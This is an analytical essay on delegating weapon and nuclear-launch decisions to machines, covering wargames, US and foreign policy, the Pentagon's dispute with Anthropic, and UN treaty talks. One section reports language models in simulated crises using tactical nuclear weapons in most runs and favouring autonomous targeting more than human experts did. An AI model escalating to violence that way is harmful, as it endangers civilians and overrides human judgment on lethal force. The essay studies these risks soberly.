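Teams that had only a vulnerability did not rush to strike before they lost contact with their forces. In the first crisis, about 60 per cent of their players said the vulnerability made them more restrained about using nuclear weapons, and in the second, 48 per cent did. Colleagues could also restrain a leader. One player who pushed for nuclear use reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive". This is unlikely to happen to a real president with minutes to decide.

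Some vulnerable teams instead gave launch authority to lower levels of command or even automated it. Schneider and colleagues write that "many teams" did this, but they do not say how many. The response form in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* lists 16 actions to tick, from diplomacy to nuclear attack, but neither predelegation nor automation is among them. Teams that wanted either had to think of it themselves, which makes the finding more striking. It also makes the choice harder to count, because a team that would have ticked a box may not have written it in.

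The article quotes four such plans:

- One team authorised lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its command system, and planned to tell Other State.
- Another would publicly "announce" that every nuclear site and submarine could retaliate if Other State used nuclear weapons or if Our State lost the war.
- A third would emphasise "dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces".
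- The last would protect its command system by "disabling to bring to an autonomous level".

All four came from the 60 teams that had a vulnerability, so at least 7 per cent of those teams planned to delegate, and the true share could be much higher. Schneider and colleagues also give no figure for the 55 teams without a vulnerability, so readers cannot check how much more often the vulnerable teams delegated.

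It is also unclear how many of these teams wanted a machine to make the decision. The first plan clearly relies on people. On a submarine with authority to retaliate, the captain would probably still decide, and an "autonomous level" could mean isolated bases acting alone. Schneider and colleagues take the plans to show that players would remove humans from the loop. Schneider also told Andersen, for *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* (2023), that players in many games wanted to automate launch completely, though they seldom explained how. The quoted plans are better evidence that players wanted a force that could fire without the cabinet than that they trusted a computer to decide when to fire.

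At least two of the four teams wanted the enemy to know about their plans. This follows Schelling's reasoning, and it is the kind of commitment Reiter expects leaders to avoid. The same two plans could also have made Our State the first to use nuclear weapons, in one case after a computer attack and in the other after losing a conventional war. The quotation marks around "announce" suggest that some players may have been bluffing.

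Committing to such a plan was also easier than it would be in reality. The teams had no opponent and never found out what happened next, so nobody had to deal with a false alarm or a commander who fired too soon. The researchers deliberately made the cyber weapon unrealistically powerful. They note that it would be unlikely to work so well unless a country had a very centralised command system with few backups.

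### Machine speed in a RAND game

For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the research institute RAND held a game about conventional weapons that could act on their own. Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, describes the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China dominates its region, while the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it. All four countries have AI and autonomous systems.

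Players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and they changed the settings during the conflict to signal resolve and commitment. For example, a player might switch a group of drones from asking permission to fire to firing at anything that approached. This is a mild form of tying one's hands, since the player can switch the drones back. The signal might work less well outside a game because, as Altmann and Sauer pointed out, a rival can't see which setting a drone is on.

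The researchers had wondered whether machines might destroy each other without anyone caring much. In the game, the fighting went on to kill people, and Wong says the first deaths "really raised the temperature". She says the machines escalated in ways the players did not expect and could not manage. RAND attributes some of this inadvertent escalation to the machines' speed.

RAND also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. If so, a player who increases autonomy to look determined also makes their forces less able to notice when the enemy starts to back down.

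This was a single game, and RAND calls the study exploratory. It cannot show whether the same players would have escalated just as far with slower weapons. The weapons were also imaginary, so the escalation partly reflects assumptions about how they would behave. The game shows one way that events could get out of control, but it provides little evidence of how likely that is.

### An AI weapon near Taiwan

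In more recent games, researchers have asked players directly how much freedom to give an AI weapon. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advise the American president during a fictional crisis set in 2026. An American aircraft carrier and its escorts faced many small Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. The teams had to recommend when the ships could fire and whether to use a new AI weapon fully automatically, only for targeting, or not at all.

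The researchers randomly varied how accurate the weapon was and how well its crew had trained. Neither made a detectable difference to what the experts recommended. This is surprising, because the officers in Lushenko's survey put more trust in more precise systems. But the researchers could have missed a fairly large effect. If half of the 48 teams had the accurate weapon, the two halves would have had to differ by up to about 28 percentage points in how often they chose an option for the result to be statistically significant.

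In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes playing a similar game that Stanford's Hoover Institution held in autumn 2025. His group of political staffers and China specialists played the generals who advise China's president. Their navy had a new AI hub that could coordinate the defences of every ship in the area and save seconds in an attack. The hub was 95 per cent accurate in tests but had never been used in combat.

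The group turned the hub on but required a human to give the final order to fire. Every other group also kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became. Their caution was reasonable. If 95 per cent accuracy means that each identification has an independent one-in-20 chance of being wrong, the hub has a 64 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in 20 identifications.

The hub then malfunctioned anyway and killed Americans. In the 2024 version, the president used the weapon and it misfired regardless of what the teams had recommended. If the 2025 script worked the same way, the accident is not evidence about whether human approval would prevent such a malfunction, though *How AI could make wars go nuclear* presents it as a sign that the players had not been cautious enough.

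### Losing contact and losing time

| Game | What players could hand over | Main danger | What players did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues | Nuclear retaliation | A cyber attack that stops launch orders | Some teams let their forces act without them |
| RAND | Control of conventional weapons | A conflict between automated forces | Changed autonomy settings to show resolve |
| Keating | A fleet's defensive fire | A sudden attack at sea | Every group kept human approval |

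Some players gave up control of nuclear weapons, while others refused to give up control of a fleet's guns. These choices seem to be the opposite of what the break-even formula implies. Under that formula, automation was the better choice on a ship under missile attack, but for nuclear forces it was the better choice only if the machines were nearly perfect.

However, the ships near Taiwan were not yet at war, and a mistaken shot could start one. If that makes acting on a false alarm 100 times as harmful as in the formula's ship example, the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm falls from 36 per cent to 0.36 per cent. A system that is wrong 5 per cent of the time is far above that limit, so the players were right to give up a few seconds.

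Human approval is also useful only if the order gets through, which is the "always" half of the always/never dilemma. The players who delegated nuclear launch therefore worried mainly about losing contact with their forces, not about responding too slowly. Jamming creates the same problem for drone pilots in Ukraine, and Eisenhower feared that an attack on the country's leadership would also stop orders from getting through.

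Differences between the games could also explain the contrast. The Hoover players could choose an existing setting that kept a human in the loop, whereas the nuclear teams had to devise their own solution to a broken command system. Keating's account covers a single session, and the players in it had seen several more years of AI's mistakes. No team faced both problems, so it is unclear whether the cautious 2025 players would also have kept control of nuclear weapons they were about to lose contact with.

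### Language models in the leader's place

Other games replace the human players with large language models, the technology behind chatbots. These games cannot show whether leaders would delegate, but they give some idea of what might happen if leaders did.

Lamparth and colleagues cite research on early American military efforts to replace wargame players with computers, which led to more "rational" play but also more use of nuclear weapons. They gave their Taiwan game to three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and asked each to simulate teams of experts. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than the human experts to let the AI weapon choose targets. GPT-3.5 was more likely than the two newer models to use the weapon fully automatically. Telling the models that every player was a strict pacifist, or an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to their choices.

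Those models are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) used newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) as opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. According to League and Dawson, tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, were used in 95 per cent of his simulations. Large-scale nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but even under acute pressure none ever used its options to withdraw or accommodate its opponent. Reiter thinks human leaders value having such a way out.

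People sometimes escalate more than models. In a Taiwan Strait game from December 2024, the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) found that the human team kept raising the stakes and signalling that it would confront China, while the AI team played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. The humans also changed their priorities during the game, while the AI team's stayed much the same.

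League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that the design of a game matters more than the model. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute and let them set their own goals. The countries avoided war, and did so again when one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson explicitly told one country to settle the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, so League and Dawson cannot tell which difference between their games and his mattered.

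If their objective led League and Dawson's players to use nuclear weapons, choosing a calmer model might not make delegation much safer. Leaders would hand a crisis to a machine to achieve something, such as keeping a territory or forcing an enemy to retreat, so the machine would usually have the same kind of objective. A human general may have the same orders, but can usually guess that the president would rather lose a border province than a capital city. Leaders might not think to tell a machine that.

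## What governments have written into policy

Officials cannot rely on a machine to infer that a president would rather lose a province than the capital, so they have to write down beforehand what it may do. Governments have published many such documents, from weapons directives to promises about nuclear launch, and these show which priorities they want others to see.

Written policy is weaker evidence of what governments would do in a war, because the same documents have to reassure allies, deter or calm rivals, and satisfy voters. In 1964, for example, President Johnson denied that the United States had predelegated authority to use nuclear weapons, although it had.

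Policies deserve more weight when following them requires a sacrifice. A rule that delays a weapon the military wants until several senior officials approve it should therefore count for more than a sentence in a summit statement, which requires almost no sacrifice.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09) is the most detailed public rule on autonomous weapons. The department first issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

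American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that "appropriate" was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances of the weapon's use, according to Just Security.

The standard also doesn't require anyone to approve each shot. If a naval commander establishes that a stretch of sea contains only enemy warships and launches a missile limited to that area for 40 minutes, then under the directive this can count as human judgment over the use of force, even though the missile selects the target ship. A commander who sent the same missile into a busy shipping lane without checking would probably fail the standard.

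The directive is more specific about engineering. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions. Military lawyers must also review the weapon.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, along with the under secretary responsible for research or for acquisition. Some systems are exempt:

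- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they choose their own targets
- human-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against very fast or numerous attacks, as long as they target objects and not people
- since 2023, human-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the same way
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical means against equipment, such as jamming a radar

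A Phalanx gun on a destroyer therefore needs no senior review, but a drone like Russia's V2U would. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) also barred semi-autonomous drones that lost contact with their operators, for example through jamming, from attacking targets that no operator had selected. An American drone designed to keep finding and attacking targets after losing its link would count as autonomous and need to go through the full process.

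The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for an urgent military need, so the strictest part of the directive may not apply when the pressure to automate is greatest. LawAI lists a policy on autonomous weapons waivers among the notable provisions of Congress's defense act for fiscal year 2026.

Critics and supporters largely agree that the directive forbids little. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon itself described the 2023 revision as "not a major policy change", and that the revision prohibited no particular weapon. The text grew from 15 pages to 24, mostly by adding ethical principles, a flowchart of the approval process and a working group to help officials through it.

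According to Just Security, a natural reading of US policy is that the military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, though the Pentagon has never said so directly. The policy's text supports a weaker conclusion, that such a weapon is permitted once it has passed review or received a waiver.

The directive also barely covers targeting software. Maven can propose a thousand targets without coming under the senior review, because it is not a weapon and a person approves each strike. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole software-driven process, from finding a target to hitting it, as a weapon system, which would extend the review to the most widespread kind of delegation.

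### Whether the directive has changed since 2023

As of March 2026, the directive had last been revised in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force. A 2023 law requires the secretary of defense to tell Congress about any change within 30 days, which makes a completely secret rewrite unlikely.

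The memorandum suggests that the White House wants autonomous weapons to be obedient. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises the instruction as ensuring that they respect the chain of command and operational authorities. A drone that attacks only where and when a general has authorised it would comply, even if no person looked at its targets.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if a quick revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Other parts of the Pentagon are moving quickly. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the new command is due to start operating by October 2027. Its approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned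 capabilities" and to win "the cost exchange", meaning that its drones should cost less than whatever the enemy loses or spends to stop them.

Congress may pass a law that prevents the Pentagon from rewriting the standard. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act that would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the existing review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft is also more precise than the directive. It would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, that the weapon keep records of how it selected targets, and that the Pentagon track failures and near misses in a central database.

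The same draft urges the military to "maximize uses" of these technologies. It also relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that weapons work against adaptive enemies, although the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that House members from both parties introduced a separate bill on human oversight in July. Congress was still working on the defence act at the start of December.

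### Promises about nuclear weapons

Governments have been readier to make promises about nuclear weapons, where the wording has varied more than the headlines suggest.

| Date | Who made the promise | What humans are to control |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | The United States, Britain and France | All actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| October 2022 | The United States, in its Nuclear Posture Review | The same actions, with a human "in the loop", when the president decides to start or stop using nuclear weapons |
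| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| November 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi, according to a US official | Military decisions made with AI |

The 2022 promises are much broader than the one from 2024 because they cover "informing" a decision about nuclear use. A satellite program that reports incoming missiles informs such a decision, so a government that kept the 2022 promises strictly would have someone like Petrov check the warning. In Lima in 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed only that humans should control the decision itself. A president could order a launch based on an algorithm's unchecked warning and still meet that standard.

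The Lima statement was nevertheless the first time that China's leader had joined an American president in such a promise. The year before, the United States had dropped similar language from its declaration on responsible military AI, which it invited other countries to endorse. The February 2023 version included the 2022 wording on nuclear weapons, but the version relaunched that November did not. American officials probably dropped it to get more countries to sign, and policy texts can change for such reasons without any change in how a government plans to run its nuclear force.

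Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.) China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), and did not limit this to military uses.

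If Bessent is right, the agreement covers far more than the Lima statement, since it would apply to conventional weapons as well as nuclear ones. But neither government has explained what counts as involvement. A captain who switches a gun to automatic mode is involved in what it does next. The agreement is also unwritten, so officers have no text to follow and neither government has one to cite if the other breaks it.

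Russia has not made a comparable promise in public. Its published nuclear doctrine, which President Putin revised in November 2024, leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president, but this does not settle what happens if he is dead or cannot be reached. Russian officials sometimes encourage uncertainty on that point. During an online quarrel with Trump in July 2025, Dmitry Medvedev, deputy head of Russia's Security Council, reminded him of the "Dead Hand". A clear promise to keep humans in control would make such threats less useful.

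These promises fit Reiter's view that leaders do not want machines to start wars, but they add little evidence for it, because a leader who does not want to automate nuclear launch gives up nothing by promising not to. It is more telling that governments have not openly announced automatic responses. By Schelling's reasoning, a state could gain from publicising one, yet even Russia only hints at having one.

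The United States has gone slightly further by putting some of this into law. An act from December 2024 makes it American policy that AI should not undermine the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. The Senate committee's draft would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets.

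### Conventional weapons in Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine

Britain's position is close to the American one. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 policy paper, the Ministry of Defence ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can mean supervising the weapon as it operates, or just setting limits before launch on what it may do. The ministry argued that constant supervision could sometimes be an unnecessary constraint, for example when a ship has to defend itself against hypersonic missiles.

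China says it supports a ban, but only on a narrow class of autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it described "unacceptable" weapons as having at least five features: they are lethal, no human controls them at any point in their task, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that take them beyond what humans expected. Hardly any military would want such a weapon. The paper defined "acceptable" weapons as ones that remain under human control, obey the laws of war and can be suspended at any time, which leaves many possible weapons in neither category.

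Russia accepts that humans should control weapons but wants each state to decide how. In a 2022 paper, it rejected the term "meaningful human control" as political and argued that limits on a weapon's targets, area and operating time could count as control, as could direct control by an operator. Russia defines a lethal autonomous weapon as an uncrewed system "other than ordnance" that works without an operator. Ordnance includes munitions, so Russia could argue that the definition excludes a drone that destroys itself on impact.

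Ukraine has published less, and its digital ministry left defence out of its 2024 white paper on regulating AI. Ukraine has endorsed the non-binding American declaration on military AI, which calls for careful testing and the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. In 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, then digital minister, called fully autonomous drones "a logical and inevitable next step". He became defence minister in January 2026.

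Suppose jamming cuts a drone's radio link, so nobody can call it back. The drone searches ten square kilometres for tanks, attacks the first one it recognises, and disables itself after 20 minutes if it finds none. The table shows how a plain reading of each government's published position would apply to this drone, though government lawyers might read some of the positions differently.

| Government | Probable treatment of the drone |
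|---|---|
| United States | Permitted if it passes both senior reviews or receives a waiver |
| Britain | Permitted if the limits on area, time and type of target count as enough human involvement |
| China | Not clearly acceptable, because nobody can suspend it, but not in the unacceptable class either, because it doesn't learn or kill indiscriminately |
| Russia | Probably not an autonomous weapon, because it is a munition |
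| Ukraine | No specific published rule |

None of these policies clearly forbids the drone, although jamming makes it one of the autonomous weapons commanders have most reason to want. The US rule comes closest to making it difficult to field, because it requires a time-consuming procedure and named officials must approve the result. China and Russia may have equally demanding internal rules that they have not published.

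### Competence and control

All these policies assume that a government controls its own weapons. That control is less certain when the important part of a weapon is software that a company built, runs and keeps updating.

Kruck and Johansen describe the problem as a trade-off between competence and control. A state turns to private experts because they can do what its own staff can't. That expertise makes them hard to supervise, since officials may not understand the work well enough to judge it. It also makes them hard to replace, which lets them bargain over how the state uses their expertise. A state that insists on full command can build the system itself or choose a more compliant supplier, but it is likely to get a worse system. *The Governor's Dilemma* (2020), edited by Kenneth Abbott and colleagues, finds similar trade-offs wherever rulers govern through others.

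Saddam Hussein faced a similar choice between capable officers and loyal ones. An AI company can refuse a government's requests, though it won't stage a coup.

A company that sells artillery shells has little say over them after delivery. An AI developer may continue to host its model, train it to decline certain requests and set conditions on its use, so it keeps some influence for as long as the military depends on the model. How much influence depends on the alternatives. If three other companies offer models that are nearly as good, a government can easily ignore one refusal. But if the refusing company's model is already part of a system that officers use every day, replacing it could take months.

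### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the military's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, would not remove its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Axios reported that the military's use of AI in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, that month had added to the tension between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

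Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human in the loop, and that using them this way would endanger troops and civilians. But he accepted the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine and thought that fully autonomous ones might eventually prove critical to national defence. He also warned that AI surveillance could combine scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not caught up.

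Pentagon officials said they had no interest in using Claude for either purpose, but they objected to a supplier deciding the matter. In their view, the law and the military's own policies already set the limits, and elected leaders and the officers under them were accountable for respecting those limits. They also thought a commander should not have to worry during an operation about whether a company agreed.

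Judging by their statements, the two sides had similar views on how the military should use Claude in the near future, but they disagreed about who should have the power to change that later. In this case, the dislike of constraints that Reiter describes led the government to oppose a restriction that would have kept humans in the loop. Leaders who want control want to decide for themselves whether to delegate, and they may still choose to do so.

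Anthropic refused a final demand to change its terms, and on 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. Officials had also threatened to use emergency powers to make Anthropic cooperate. Amodei pointed out that these threats were contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. Claude was still part of Maven when the war with Iran began on 28 February, so the Pentagon was relying on a supplier it had just decided to drop, the trade-off that Kruck and Johansen describe.

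Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under another law, giving more weight to the military's need to manage its AI supply during a war. The two rulings, neither of them final, left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies while the cases continued.

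NSPM-11 then made the government's position general policy. Small Wars Journal reports that it directs agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum. Agencies can grant exceptions for no more than a year and must report them to the White House. Whatever the courts finally decide about Anthropic, other suppliers now know that they might lose government contracts over a similar refusal.

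The Pentagon also had alternatives. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for classified work. The part of the contract that OpenAI published lets the military use the models for any lawful purpose, except to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. For most weapons, the main policy is Directive 3000.09, which does not require a human to approve each attack. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so loosening the directive later would not relax the contract's limits. It also says it will keep its models on remote servers and not install them on weapons. That would make the models difficult to use in a drone that has lost its communications link.

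## How the studies are used in the debate over rules

OpenAI's contract binds only one company and one government. Rules that also cover rival armies require an agreement between states, which governments have discussed since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This UN treaty has 128 members and restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate agreements called protocols. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, the members had to decide whether to start negotiating a protocol on autonomous weapons.

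### The Geneva conference

Most governments seemed to want negotiations. According to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026), 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee on 29 October for the CCW to start negotiating "an instrument". Nine abstained, and only the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. But an instrument can be a set of voluntary guidelines, so the vote overstates support for a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted fewer treaty supporters, and according to Jurist, even those included states that were merely open to negotiating one.

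Voters may be keener than governments on a treaty to control AI weapons. Løvold cites a survey in which 94 per cent of British respondents supported one. But the Future of Life Institute, which commissioned the survey, campaigns for such a treaty, and respondents could support "control" without agreeing to give up any particular weapon.

Seven countries, including Brazil, Ireland and Mexico, pushed hardest for a binding protocol. According to Løvold, they wanted a draft in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian diplomat due to chair the relevant committee, proposed 2028. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

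The CCW decides by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. Delegates negotiated until almost 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The table is based on Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

| When | What the text asked members to do |
|---|---|
| Schialer's proposal, 23 October | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to spell out existing law |
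| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's delegates reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russians were stalling while the Americans looked for wording everyone could accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Løvold, whose organisation campaigns for a treaty, blames both governments.

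An expert group will draft a text in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding. Any member can still block a binding version. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, nevertheless called the outcome of the talks a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

It is hard to tell exactly what each state wanted. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026) lists France and Germany among 50 states that asked in October for a strict mandate to negotiate. A later Bot Mutiny article, also based on the Guardian's reporting, lists them among the states that resisted a binding law. China expressed some support for a protocol, but in 2022 it had offered to ban only weapons that hardly any army would want. A state's support for a treaty is therefore weak evidence of which weapons it would give up.

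### What a rule on human control would contain

The British campaign group Article 36 began promoting the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and it became the best-known demand of those who want a treaty. Almost nobody opposes the demand, because it doesn't specify which weapons would fail to meet it.

By September 2026 the CCW's expert group had a draft with a paragraph on "human control and judgment", which combined the campaigners' favourite word with the Americans'. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists its main parts:

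- a responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess whether an attack is lawful and ethical
- limits on the type of target, the area, the duration, the scale and the number of engagements
- a guarantee that only a human can change the targets or the mission
- a way to deactivate or neutralise the weapon

None of these requires a person to approve each attack. Human Rights Watch urged states to keep the paragraph and also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The expert group instead adopted a report that Løvold calls heavily watered down.

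The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has proposed stricter rules. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on any whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. Armies could use other autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, with limits on targets, time and area. A human would have to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene, or the weapon would have to destroy or disable itself where necessary.

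The jammed drone described earlier searches ten square kilometres for tanks and disables itself after 20 minutes. Under the ICRC's proposed rules, an army could probably use it on an empty stretch of steppe, if disabling itself is an acceptable substitute for supervision. The army could not use it around a village where people still live. That would be a serious restriction in Ukraine, so the proposal goes well beyond what armies already do.

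### Militaries already want control

Opponents of a treaty point out that commanders have their own reasons to avoid weapons they can't control. A drone that picks the wrong vehicle wastes a munition, may kill friendly soldiers and could start a fight that nobody ordered. In this view, governments should test weapons thoroughly, agree on norms for their use and adopt confidence-building measures, which make accidents and misunderstandings less likely. In 1972, for example, the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules for ships and aircraft that met at sea. According to Bot Mutiny, the United States would largely leave each state to impose its own controls under existing law.

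A ban could also do harm if it kept people in jobs that machines do better. Robert Work found that people made most of the misidentifications behind American-caused civilian casualties in Afghanistan, which supports this worry. In his Texas National Security Review interview, Horowitz asked of any military algorithm, "What was doing the job before, and how good was it?" That is the right comparison, but it requires error rates for the machine and the people in the same conditions, and armies rarely publish either.

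Horowitz also argued that education, training and procedures can protect against automation bias. The experiment he cited, which he ran with Kahn, provides only limited support because its published rates combined switches to right answers with switches to wrong ones. The West Point study did not find that a background in AI had a separate effect on whether people followed wrong advice. Neither study randomly assigned some people to receive training and compared them with the rest. Training may well work, but the evidence is weaker than an army would want before relying on it.

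Reiter's history is the best evidence that leaders want control, but it is about decisions to go to war. The claim that testing and norms are enough must also hold for the far more numerous decisions made below that level.

### Whether nuclear restraint carries over to drones

Someone who cites Reiter to predict how armies will use drones assumes that leaders treat conventional weapons as they treat nuclear ones. So far leaders have treated them differently, letting Phalanx fire by itself while keeping people in charge of nuclear launch. This is sensible, since a nuclear mistake would be much worse.

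The opposite inference, that giving drones more freedom leads to letting a computer launch nuclear weapons, is also weak. States have used automatic guns for more than four decades, and as far as is known, none has let a computer launch nuclear weapons.

But Horowitz notes that nuclear warning relies partly on sensors that armed forces also use in conventional war. As AI spreads through those sensors, it will shape what a president hears about a possible nuclear attack, even if the government keeps it out of the systems built only for nuclear weapons. Rules that apply only to nuclear launch would not cover AI in these shared sensors.

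The prediction also assumes that operators and junior commanders want what heads of government want. A president who delegates the start of a war gives up the decision that matters most to them, while a drone pilot who lets software steer the last 500 metres gives up little and may save their own unit. Some mistakes also have milder consequences for the pilot. If the drone hits a bus, the passengers' families suffer most, and the political damage may fall on a government far away.

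Leaders can try to impose their own priorities through orders and rules of engagement. Lyndon Johnson's example in Vietnam suggests that they will do this mainly for autonomous weapons that might draw them into a bigger conflict.

### Competition will wear control away

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's president, say that "a race towards greater autonomy" in weapons has already begun, according to Al-Monitor (2026). A commander who wants to keep a person in charge will stop doing so if the enemy's machines react faster or keep working when jammed. Voluntary norms would then fail when the pressure was greatest, so states need binding law. The ICRC has long argued that armed forces adopt autonomy to attack ever faster. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warns that inaction would leave civilians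 dangerously exposed.

Part of the case for acting soon is that weapons programmes become harder to restrict once they are under way. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, argues that programmes gain supporters once they are funded, that units come to depend on the weapons they have, and that doctrine adapts to those weapons. ARI is writing about American law, but its argument applies equally well to a treaty.

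The ICRC's own description of current practice only partly fits the idea of a race. It says armies typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually away from civilians, and that people supervise almost all of these weapons in real time. That is a lot of restraint after decades of military competition. But the ICRC sees a recent trend towards using the weapons in more places and against more kinds of target. Al-Monitor reported in August 2026 that experts knew of no confirmed case in which a fully autonomous weapon had directly targeted people.

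Altmann and Sauer's work explains why a race could happen, but the evidence on motives is mixed. The US Army adopted Patriot's automatic mode because Scuds were too fast for people to handle, and whether China or Russia had a technology made no clear difference to trust among the officers in Lushenko's study. In Ukraine the main pressure towards autonomy comes from jamming. This is a kind of competition, since the enemy does the jamming, but engineers can relieve some of the pressure without a treaty, for example by using a fibre-optic cable to keep a drone under its pilot's control.

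The ICRC cites the 1868 St Petersburg Declaration on exploding bullets and the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers as evidence that early bans work. States agreed to both before the weapons had spread. They also gave up little, because neither weapon was likely to decide a war, whereas armies hope for much more from autonomous drones.

Anti-personnel mines are a closer comparison, because armies had used them widely and many officers valued them. Most states nevertheless joined the 1997 treaty that bans them. In 2025, however, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they would leave. Competition can therefore weaken a treaty as well as a voluntary norm. Supporters of binding law can fairly reply that these notices came only after 28 years and a large war nearby, and that most members stayed.

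### The human only presses the button

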